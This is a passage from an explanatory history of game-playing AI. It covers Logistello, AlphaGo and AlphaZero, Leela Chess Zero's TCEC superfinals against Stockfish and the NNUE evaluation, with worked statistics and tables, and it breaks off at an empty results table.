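Deep search works well in Othello, which has no dice. Players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs trapped between their own, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Michael Buro's program Logistello combined deep search with a learned evaluation that was not a neural network.

Logistello's evaluation, like a hand-written one, was a weighted sum of features. Each feature was an arrangement of discs in a particular area, such as an edge, a diagonal or a corner region. Each square can be black, white or empty, so a line of eight squares has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, too many for a person to weigh one by one. Buro chose the areas and used statistical regression to set the weights so that their sum predicted the final difference in discs as closely as possible. According to Buro's *Frequently asked questions about the match*, the program drew its knowledge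 from millions of example positions. During a game it only had to look up the weights and add them, which was fast enough for deep alpha-beta search.

Buro also used statistics to decide which lines to search deeply, in a method called ProbCut. A shallow search usually predicts the result of a deeper one fairly well, and Buro measured how large the errors tended to be. Suppose a line must be worth at least 8 discs to affect the choice of move, a shallow search scores it at −2, and the typical error is 4. The line would matter only if the shallow score were too low by at least 10 discs, which is 2.5 times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 0.6%, so the program can skip the deeper search and use the time on other lines.

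In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, Logistello played the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in Princeton and won all six games. The *Match Rules* gave each side two hours per game. If the two had been equally strong and draws impossible, Logistello would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six, so the result is much stronger evidence of superiority than Deep Blue's one-point win. Buro's *Tournament Results* also lists a score of 22 out of 22 for Logistello against other programs in Princeton that year.

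Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, roughly 800 times fewer than Deep Blue averaged in its longer searches. Both programs looked about 13 plies ahead. A typical Othello position has only about ten legal moves, so a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to 13 plies scores about 11 million end positions. With 35 moves per position, as in chess, it would score 66 billion. Buro pointed out that Othello is unusually hard for humans to calculate because one move can change much of the board. The 6–0 score therefore reflects human weakness at look-ahead as well as the quality of Logistello's evaluation.

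Learned evaluation and deep search already worked together in Othello in 1997. The top chess engines didn't combine them until AlphaZero in 2017 and Stockfish in 2020.

### What made learned evaluation pay early

In both games, human knowledge was a weak alternative to learning. According to Tesauro, experts had substantially revised how they judged backgammon and Othello positions over the previous 20 years, so a programmer who copied current opinion might be copying mistakes. Chess programmers also had to write their evaluations by hand, but deep search made up for many of the gaps in them.

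Useful evaluations were fairly simple. In backgammon, a program using a weighted sum of the raw board numbers played better than a typical human beginner, and it learned the weights within a few thousand games of self-play. The dice also helped training, because they led the program into varied positions and ensured that even random games ended. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it. He also thought that self-play without dice would need added randomness, or a program might keep learning from the same narrow range of positions.

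Evaluation speed also mattered. TD-Gammon's networks were at least 100 times slower than simple weighted sums, but this made little difference when the program searched only one or two plies. Logistello searched deeply, and its learned evaluation needed only quick table look-ups. A chess program would have needed a network more complex than Logistello's tables, and a slow network would have reduced its search depth by several plies.

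Chess also required a different way of training. The Chessprogramming wiki describes TD-Leaf, a version of temporal-difference learning from the late 1990s that adjusts the evaluation of the position at the end of the program's expected line of play, instead of the position on the board. This fits the evaluation to the positions a search scores.

Like backgammon, Go has too many legal moves for deep search, so a good learned evaluation would have been very valuable. But the small networks of the 1990s couldn't judge Go positions well enough, and Go programmers had to wait another two decades for a network that could.

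## AlphaGo and AlphaZero, where a learned network guided the search

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to evaluate Go positions well enough to beat top professionals. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers had spent the previous decade developing.

### Go before AlphaGo

For decades, alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation failed to produce a strong Go program. With 200 legal moves per position, a perfectly ordered search to eight plies scores 3.2 billion end positions, compared with 3 million in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, names the difficulty of evaluating positions as the other main obstacle, besides the size of the search. A chess programmer can start by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives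 may depend on a fight dozens of moves later.

MCTS reduced both problems by searching selectively and playing random games. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that their program MoGo was the first to reach dan (master) level on a small 9×9 board. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues write in *The grand challenge of computer Go* that by 2012 MCTS programs played at "human-master levels" and were beginning to challenge top professionals.

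The paper on AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, described those programs more modestly as strong amateurs and noted that they contained a lot of human knowledge. Hand-written features guided their random games and helped choose which moves to explore.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo replaced most of this hand-written knowledge with two networks. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. When DeepMind trained a value network on human games, the network largely memorised the results, so DeepMind generated 30 million new games for it by self-play. During a game, the policy network narrowed the search to likely moves. The value network and fast simulated games together evaluated the positions the search reached.

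Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier MCTS programs, which simulated thousands of games per move. With search, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Five games is a small sample, but in January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

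### How search trained the network

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that, like AlphaZero's, outputs move probabilities p and a value v. It started with random weights and improved by repeating these steps:

1. The best network so far plays against itself. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 rounds of MCTS guided by the network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
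2. The program converts the visit counts into probabilities, π. A move with 1,120 of the 1,600 visits gets 0.70. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
3. At the end of the game, the program stores each position with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
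4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The fourth step minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, summed over all moves a. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training data.

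Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the search then visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The targets are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term is 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the targets. Training therefore raises the probability of the second move from 0.30 toward 0.70. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate.

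The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. Once the network has learned to suggest those moves, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. The game results provide a check from outside the network, since the rules determine who won. Training a network to reproduce the results of a search is called amortised planning. The program does the searching during training, and afterwards gets part of the benefit in a single pass through the network.

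AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate positions through self-play, as TD-Gammon had, but it also learned which moves to examine, and its search supplied the training examples.

Those examples were more useful than human ones. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted 54% of professional moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, using four of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

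AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn them early. A person can follow a ladder one forced move at a time, and judging a ladder's outcome in a single pass is plausibly harder for a network.

### The same network with and without search

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested two players that used it. One used the network to guide a search, with five seconds per move. The other played the move the network gave the highest probability, without searching.

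| Player | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 graphics cards |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | not given |

Playing on learned intuition alone, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search and 176 graphics cards to beat a professional two years earlier. That gap gives the network an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

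Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. No one could measure such a gap directly, so the figure depends on results against players in between. Self-play also tends to inflate ratings, which is why Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan and Lee in the calculation. Elo ratings also assume that players don't beat each other in cycles, and some Go programs do. Still, the gap is so large that none of this casts doubt on whether AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search.

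The comparison measures only how much search helped during play. Search had also helped train the network, which learned its moves from millions of games played with search.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero used nearly the same loop for chess, shogi and Go. Its network predicted an average result instead of a winner, to allow for draws, and DeepMind updated it continually instead of testing each new version against the previous best. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. The speed impressed newspapers, but it depended on the 5,000 TPUs DeepMind used to generate the games. A single TPU would have needed about five years for the full run.

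DeepMind published two sets of matches against Stockfish 8, the 2016 TCEC champion. Silver and colleagues reported the first in their 2017 preprint. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the second a year later in a *Science* paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
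| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Implied Elo lead | 100 | 52 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The margins of error on the two Elo leads are roughly 33 and 8 points, so the lead in the second match was probably smaller but much more certain.

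The 2018 paper also tested AlphaZero with less time than its opponents. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions and still won. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when Stockfish had 30 times as much time. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo with equal time, and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

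Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a leading grandmaster, noticed that in the first games DeepMind released, Stockfish would rate its position as fine for about 20 moves, and then its score would quickly get worse. This suggests that AlphaZero's network detected long-term advantages before Stockfish's search could reach them, although DeepMind had published only ten games at that point.

### Objections and the rematch

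Many chess programmers thought the 2017 match was unfair to Stockfish. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, quotes a detailed complaint from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors:

- Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to think longer, which was useless at a fixed minute per move.
- The version was a year old.
- It ran with 64 threads, far more than anyone had tested properly.
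- Its hash table, the memory in which an engine stores positions it has already examined, was much too small for that many threads.

A post in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* explains the last problem. At 70 million positions a second and ten bytes per position, Stockfish was writing 700 megabytes a second into a one-gigabyte table, so it overwrote positions almost as soon as it saved them.

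In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura calls the match "dishonest" because Stockfish needs an opening book (a store of prepared opening moves) to play its best, although he didn't think a book would have changed the winner. He also complains that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. He was wrong about both programs' hardware. AlphaZero used thousands of chips for training but only four TPUs to play, and Stockfish ran 64 threads, which few laptops could do.

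The 2018 matches resolved most of these complaints. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, Stockfish had the settings from its 2016 TCEC superfinal, with 44 threads on 44 cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table and a database of solved endgames. It could also decide how long to spend on each move, while AlphaZero always used a twentieth of its remaining time. The main match still used Stockfish 8, but AlphaZero did about equally well against a development version from January 2018. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, though it lost more games in that match. Silver and colleagues attribute some of those losses to the random variation they added to AlphaZero's openings to avoid repeated games.

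Romstad had correctly predicted many more draws under normal conditions. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. The new settings probably contributed, but the longer games may have too, since they tend to produce more draws.

The two programs still had different hardware, since Stockfish couldn't use TPUs. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) says a TPU of that generation ran networks about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. The time-odds matches are more informative because AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, so better hardware could explain the victory only if it made AlphaZero more than ten times faster.

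Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the matches. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, explained in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that the program was closely tied to the company's own systems, and that releasing it would take a lot of work for little scientific value. DeepMind published detailed pseudocode instead. Stockfish also kept improving during 2018, and Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, thought the latest Stockfish would probably beat AlphaZero under TCEC conditions. Leela Chess Zero later made it possible to test AlphaZero's approach in public tournaments.

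Silver and colleagues reported in the preprint that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, but this claim remains doubtful. The main text of the *Science* paper doesn't repeat it, and the paper's time-odds matches varied only AlphaZero's time. Those matches show that AlphaZero needed much less search than Stockfish, but not which program would gain more from additional search.

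### Trading training for search in Hex

AlphaZero did a huge amount of computation before its matches and comparatively little during them. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation before a match could replace computation during it, and vice versa, in Hex. In this game, two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two sides. The rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones used a program called MoHex as a fixed standard for his ratings because it plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

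Jones trained about 200 small versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the games.

All of these players used a 64-node search. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from one node to 512. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search computation. As a formula:

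search computation ∝ (training computation)^−1.18

The exponent is 1.18 because 10^1.18 is about 15. The trade-off held down to a single node, where the program evaluates the current position without looking ahead.

Suppose a program trained with 10^15 operations needs 1.5 billion operations of search per move to reach a certain strength. With 10^16 operations of training, it would need only 100 million to reach the same strength. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.1 million operations per node for one of Jones's networks, so the search would shrink from about 360 nodes to 24. The additional training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 1.4 billion on each move, so it reduces total computation after about 6.4 million moves. A program that will play millions of games should therefore train longer, but more search may be better for a program that has to solve a single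 hard position.

Jones had expected search computation to be much "cheaper" than training computation, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might occur. Self-play training also consists largely of running searches, so when extra training replaces search during a game, part of what replaces it is search done beforehand.

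Jones's rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training may not apply to games larger than 9×9 Hex, where the board is so small that a network with half a million parameters is enough for perfect play. If the rate held in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network would need nearly 20,000 times as much training to make up the 2,130 points that search added. The real figure could be much higher or lower, but even at a favourable rate, replacing search can take far more training.

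Later research supports parts of Jones's result. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fitted a curve to his data on search size and accurately predicted the strength of players with larger searches. This confirms that strength rose predictably with search in his experiments, but it adds no new data. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that strength also rose predictably with training computation in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

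Neumann and Gros also found that the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute was to train a large network and stop long before it had finished improving. If the same held in chess and Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with the same training compute by using a network up to 100 times larger. But each node would then have taken longer to evaluate, and with a time limit on each move, a smaller network that allows more search can be the better choice.

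## Leela Chess Zero against Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, Stockfish played five TCEC superfinals in a row against engines with large neural networks, four of them against Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation and examined far more positions than its opponents. It won three of the matches and Leela won two, all by small margins.

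### How volunteers trained Leela

Gary Linscott, who also worked on Stockfish, led the Leela Chess Zero project, which began publicly in January 2018. He and his colleagues adapted Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Leela Chess Zero learned and searched in much the same way as AlphaZero.

Volunteers generated Leela's training games on their own computers, since the project had nothing like DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs. They ran a small program that downloaded the latest network, played games with it and sent the games to a central server, which used them to train the next network. Anyone could also train a separate network on the shared games, and a volunteer, Sergio Vieri, trained the one that played in the Season 17 superfinal.

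Leela first played in TCEC in April 2018, in the lowest division. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one because its opponent crashed. By the end of that year it had won three divisions in a row and reached the Premier Division, where it qualified for the superfinal by drawing with Stockfish in the last game.

### Five superfinals

| Season | Ended | Winner | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Elo lead | Points above 50 | 95% margin |
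|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5–49.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5–46.5 | 24 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 16 | October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 14, 81, 5 | 54.5–45.5 | 31 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 | April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5–47.5 | 17 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 23, 61, 16 | 53.5–46.5 | 24 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

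The Season 14 match would have been tied if Leela had won game 65 or drawn game 66. In game 65, Leela reached a winning endgame but didn't find the win, and the game was drawn under the 50-move rule. Under the previous season's rules, TCEC would already have awarded Leela the game. In game 66, Stockfish's opening advantage had almost disappeared when the internet connection to Leela's server failed. The rules required a restart, and after another failure and restart, Stockfish won. TCEC then began resuming interrupted games instead of restarting them, according to *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019), the official report on the following season.

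Leela won its first title less dramatically. It led by five wins to one after 26 games and by eight to three after 40, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 15 superfinal, games 91-100* (2019).

Stockfish took the title back from Leela in Season 18 without a neural network. Sadler reports in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish had a neural evaluation by the following season, and calls the older version "Stockfish Classical".

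### What 100 games can establish

The last column of the table shows how far a score could plausibly differ from the engines' true strength by luck. For Season 17, the calculation is:

1. Leela averaged 0.525 points a game. The average of its squared scores was 0.17 × 1² + 0.71 × 0.5² = 0.3475.
2. The variance was 0.3475 − 0.525² = 0.072, so a typical game differed from the average by √0.072 = 0.268 points.
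3. Over 100 games, the standard error of the total was 0.268 × √100 = 2.68 points, and the 95% margin was 1.96 × 2.68 = 5.3 points.

Leela's true expected score was therefore probably between 47 and 58, or anywhere from a 19-point Elo deficit to a 54-point lead. TCEC would have needed about 440 games to show that an engine scoring 52.5% is stronger.

This calculation treats the games as independent, although the engines played each opening twice. Sadler's *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* lists seven pairs in which White won both games. Leela won nine of the 50 pairs, Stockfish won five, and 36 were tied. Calculating from pairs reduces the margin to about 4 points, which is still more than Leela's 2.5.

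Of the five matches, only Stockfish's win over AllieStein was larger than its margin of error, and only slightly. If the engines had been equally strong in every match, there would still have been about a 23% chance of at least one such result.

Across its four matches against Stockfish, Leela won 56 games, drew 292 and lost 52, for a score of 202–198. That implies a lead of 3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 18. Both engines and their hardware changed between matches, so this is an average over almost two years, but neither engine is likely to have been more than about 20 points stronger on average. Even Leela's drop from 53.5 points in Season 15 to 46.5 in Season 18 is just within the margin of error for a difference between two such matches.

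### The Chess.com championships

Leela's clearest win over Stockfish came in Chess.com's 13th Computer Chess Championship. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) describes a 200-game final in April 2020, with 15 minutes a side plus five seconds a move. Leela won 19 games, drew 174 and lost seven. It finished 6 points above an even score, and the same calculation gives a margin of error of about 5 points. The result implies an Elo lead of 21, with a plausible range from 4 to 38.

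This was one of many events, and citing only the clearest result exaggerates the evidence for Leela. Its wider record at Chess.com is still impressive. Leela came second or third in each of the first six championships, won the seventh in April 2019, and won four in a row from the 11th to the 14th.

### Graphics cards against processor cores

A large network needs a huge number of simple multiplications, which a graphics card can do in parallel. Stockfish's search was written for ordinary processor cores and couldn't use a graphics card. TCEC ran the two kinds of engine on separate machines, and supporters of both sides argued about whether the machines were equivalent.

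| Season | Stockfish's machine | Neural engines' machine |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 | 44 cores | one RTX 2080 Ti and one RTX 2080 |
| 17 | 88 cores, running 176 threads | four RTX 2080 Ti |
| 18 | largely unchanged | four V100 |

TCEC doubled the number of processor cores for Season 17 before it had arranged better graphics cards. To keep qualification fair, it planned separate leagues for engines that ran on processors and engines that ran on graphics cards. It later hired a server with four graphics cards for the Premier Division, and saved money by playing all the games between processor-based engines first.

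glbchess64 (2020), in *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report*, on the Leela project's website, argued during the superfinal that Stockfish was only holding on because of its 176 threads. A Stockfish supporter could have made the same complaint about Leela's four graphics cards.

Testers tried to settle such arguments with a standard ratio of speeds. In DeepMind's first match, Stockfish had examined 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero, and testers used this as their reference point:

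Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish's positions per second

A ratio of 1 means the same balance as in DeepMind's first match, and a higher ratio favours Leela. DeepMind's second match had a ratio of 0.875.

The ratio gave testers a common way to describe their conditions, but there was no reason to call a value of 1 fair, since DeepMind hadn't chosen its hardware as a neutral standard. The ratio also depends on the network, because a larger network evaluates fewer positions per second on the same graphics card but may evaluate each one more accurately. Matching the machines by price or electricity use would avoid that problem, but the two methods could give different answers, and prices change.

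Requiring every engine to run only on processor cores would have been simple, but it would have prevented Leela from competing at the top. In Season 16, TCEC ran a processor-only version of Leela in its lowest league as a benchmark. It scored 26.5 out of 34, three points behind ScorpioNN, another neural engine. ScorpioNN later finished last in the Premier Division without winning a game, while Leela with graphics cards was unbeaten in the same division.

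Stockfish took the TCEC title from Leela in Season 18, in 2020. Hardware changes don't explain the result, because TCEC had improved the graphics cards since Season 17 and left the processors largely as they were. In *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler emphasises Stockfish's software, which its developers had updated "at a furious pace" between the Premier Division and the superfinal.

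### Where each engine won its games

Matthew Sadler, a British grandmaster, wrote about all five superfinals. His reports suggest that the two engines were about equally strong overall but good at different kinds of position.

In Season 17, Leela was most dangerous with White in the French, Benoni and King's Indian defences. These openings often lead to blocked pawns in the centre, so an advantage may take dozens of moves to have any effect. Stockfish was at its best in the Open Sicilian, where the pieces have open lines and a game can depend on one precise sequence of moves. In the seven pairs of games in which White won both, Stockfish took an average of 62 moves to win and Leela took 134.

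Sadler's reports also give both engines' evaluations during some of the games. Positive numbers favour White:

| Game | Moment | Stockfish's evaluation | Leela's evaluation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 17, game 33 | White attacks the king, move 32 | 3.77 | 0.28 | Stockfish, as White |
| Season 18, game 24 | Both kings exposed, move 41 | 6.68 | 0.77 | Stockfish, as White |
| Season 18, game 65 | White gives up its queen, move 21 | 0.19 | 1.46 | Leela, as White |

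Sadler points out that Leela's numbers tend to be lower for the same advantage, but that can't explain gaps this large. In the first two games, Stockfish's search had found a winning attack that barely showed in Leela's evaluation. In the third, Leela gave up its queen for two minor pieces and was already three pawns behind, but Black's king had no good defence. Stockfish's evaluation didn't rise to 2.41 until a move later.

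Leela was also better at recognising fortresses, positions in which a player has less material but the opponent can't break through. In game 61 of Season 17, Leela deliberately entered one and evaluated it as close to equal, while Stockfish evaluated it as clearly better or even winning for itself. The game was drawn. An engine that combines deep search with an evaluation based largely on material is naturally prone to this error, because the extra material is still there at the end of every line it searches, so the score stays high even if no line makes progress.

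Leela's weaknesses were tactical mistakes and poor use of its time. It often moved its pieces back and forth in a good position until it had little time left beyond the five seconds added for each move. In game 16 of Season 17, it gave up two pawns trying to win from a better position, and lost.

These differences were only tendencies. Leela outscored Stockfish in the Sicilian Dragon in both Seasons 17 and 18, although Sadler had expected such a sharp opening to suit Stockfish. In Season 18, Stockfish defended several bad French positions successfully and played the King's Indian much better than before. Sadler also chose games for their interest, and his reports don't compare results across every type of opening.

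If the engines had different strengths, the organisers' choice of openings could affect who won. Sadler describes the Season 18 openings as somewhat sharper than those of Season 17, and the number of decisive games rose from 29 to 39. The sharper openings may have helped Stockfish, but its developers had also improved the program, and the match result isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### Komodo MCTS and AllieStein

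Two other engines help show whether Leela's strength came from its network or its search method. Komodo, a former TCEC champion, used a hand-written evaluation and alpha-beta search. Its developers also entered Komodo MCTS, which kept the hand-written evaluation but replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search.

Komodo MCTS rose from the lowest division to the Premier Division within Season 14, then TCEC disqualified it for crashing three times. It played in the Premier Division for the next three seasons and finished behind ordinary Komodo in each. Over those seasons, Komodo scored 62 points out of 120 and Komodo MCTS scored 52. Crashes and fewer processor threads lowered Komodo MCTS's score in Season 15, but probably not by ten points. Monte Carlo tree search was evidently no advantage with Komodo's hand-written evaluation, so Leela's success probably depended mainly on its network.

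Grouping engines by their search method hides this difference. Haworth and Hernandez kept a running score of the Season 15 Premier Division games between the three engines that used Monte Carlo tree search and the five that used alpha-beta. After four of the six rounds, the Monte Carlo group had won nine games, drawn 45 and lost six. That group included both Leela, which didn't lose a game in the division, and Komodo MCTS, which finished sixth out of eight.

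AllieStein combined Allie, a new version of the search written by Adam Treat, with Stein, a network that Mark Jordan trained on games between other engines instead of self-play. In Season 15, AllieStein climbed from the lowest division to fourth place in the Premier Division, despite a castling bug that contributed to a loss in only 20 moves.

In Season 16, AllieStein reached the superfinal ahead of Leela by half a point. Leela lost no games and AllieStein lost four, but AllieStein won 14 to Leela's nine, mostly because it was better at beating weaker opponents. Its success shows that a top neural engine didn't have to learn from its own self-play, although it did need good games from other engines.

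AllieStein's superfinal against Stockfish resembled Leela's matches. Sadler's *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes AllieStein's win in game 3, in which Stockfish evaluated a position as exactly equal when its pawn structure was already seriously bad. In game 14, AllieStein held a difficult position for 20 moves and then overlooked a fairly simple tactic.

By July 2020, TCEC superfinals had included engines that combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search and engines that combined hand-written evaluations with alpha-beta search, and neither combination had a clear lead. No finalist had yet used a neural evaluation inside alpha-beta search.

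## Stockfish with a neural evaluation, from 2020 to today

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers put a small neural network inside its alpha-beta search. Stockfish has won all eleven TCEC superfinals since then, nine of them against Leela. The network's design, called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from computer shogi.

### Yu Nasu's evaluation for shogi

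By 2018, most of the strongest shogi programs scored a position with a very long weighted sum. Each term represented an arrangement of three pieces, and machine learning had set the weights. The sum was quick to update after a move because the program only had to subtract the weights of the few arrangements that had disappeared and add the weights of the few new ones.

*EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) points out that a weighted sum like this can't directly express that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. A neural network can, but most shogi programs that used one needed a graphics card and evaluated positions in batches to save time. Batches are awkward for alpha-beta search, which uses each score to decide which lines to skip next.

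Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, designed a network, called an NNUE, that could evaluate one position at a time on an ordinary processor. He chose its size so that a program could examine about as many positions per second as it had with the weighted sum. His paper contained no experiments and referred readers to the results of that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, where the first program with an NNUE was about to play.

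### How the network updates after a move

cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains the first chess version. The network's first layer has two halves, one for each king. The inputs to each half are yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of other piece, which makes 40,960 facts. Another 64 unused inputs, left over from shogi, bring the total to 41,024.

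Only about 30 of these facts can be true at once, because a chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. Each fact has a column of 256 weights. The network adds up the columns for the facts that are true, along with a fixed starting column, to get 256 sums for each king.

Suppose White's king is on g1 and White's knight on f3 takes a pawn on e5. In the half for White's king, two facts stop being true and one becomes true. Here is the update for two of the 256 sums, with invented weights:

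| Step | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 50 | 20 |
| Subtract the column for "my knight on f3" (12, −5) | 38 | 25 |
| Add the column for "my knight on e5" (31, 8) | 69 | 33 |
| Subtract the column for "their pawn on e5" (−9, 4) | 78 | 29 |

The engine updates the other 254 sums in the same way, then does the same for Black's king with a different set of columns. When the search takes the move back, the engine reverses the additions and subtractions. For a move without a capture, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the formula

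r′ = r − w₄₂ + w₅₅

Here r is the list of sums, and w₄₂ and w₅₅ are the columns for the piece's old and new squares.

The saving is enormous compared with multiplying every input by its weights, as a program would in an ordinary network:

| Method | Columns per king | Additions for both kings |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the inputs | 41,024 | 21,004,288 |
| Add the columns for 30 pieces | 30 | 15,360 |
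| Update after a capture | 3 | 1,536 |
| Update after any other move | 2 | 1,024 |

King moves are the exception. When White's king moves, every fact in White's half changes, so the engine has to add up that half again from the pieces on the board. Black's half doesn't include White's king, so it changes only if that king captures something or castles, which also moves a rook.

The rest of the calculation has four steps:

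1. The engine joins the two halves into 512 numbers, starting with the half for the player to move. It raises any number below 0 to 0 and lowers any number above 127 to 127.
2. A second layer turns the 512 numbers into 32, and the engine scales and limits them in the same way.
3. A third layer turns those 32 numbers into another 32.
4. The last layer turns them into a single score.

Without the limits at 0 and 127, the four layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum and would have the weakness that Nasu wanted to remove.

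The later layers take 17,440 multiplications, and the engine must repeat them all for every position it evaluates. That is more than ten times as many operations as the update takes, which is why these layers are so small. They use 8-bit whole numbers, which a processor can multiply dozens at a time.

The network's input does not include whether a king may still castle or whether a pawn has just advanced two squares. The network doesn't need this information because the search applies the rules and uses the network only to score the positions at the end of each line.

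### From shogi to Stockfish 12

YaneuraOu, an open-source shogi engine by Motohiro Isozaki, already combined NNUE with a search based on Stockfish's. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Isozaki predicted in 2019 that NNUE would make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. That year another shogi programmer, Hisayori Noda, built a version of Stockfish with NNUE, partly to give something back to the chess project.

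Few chess programmers took an interest in NNUE until the summer of 2020, when volunteers began training better networks. Sergio Vieri, who had trained the network Leela used to win its Season 17 title, trained Stockfish's first default network. A few people could train a strong NNUE in days, while Leela had needed a large community to generate its self-play games.

The developers tested the new evaluation against the hand-written one before adopting it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results:

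| Time per side | Threads | Games | NNUE's wins, draws and losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
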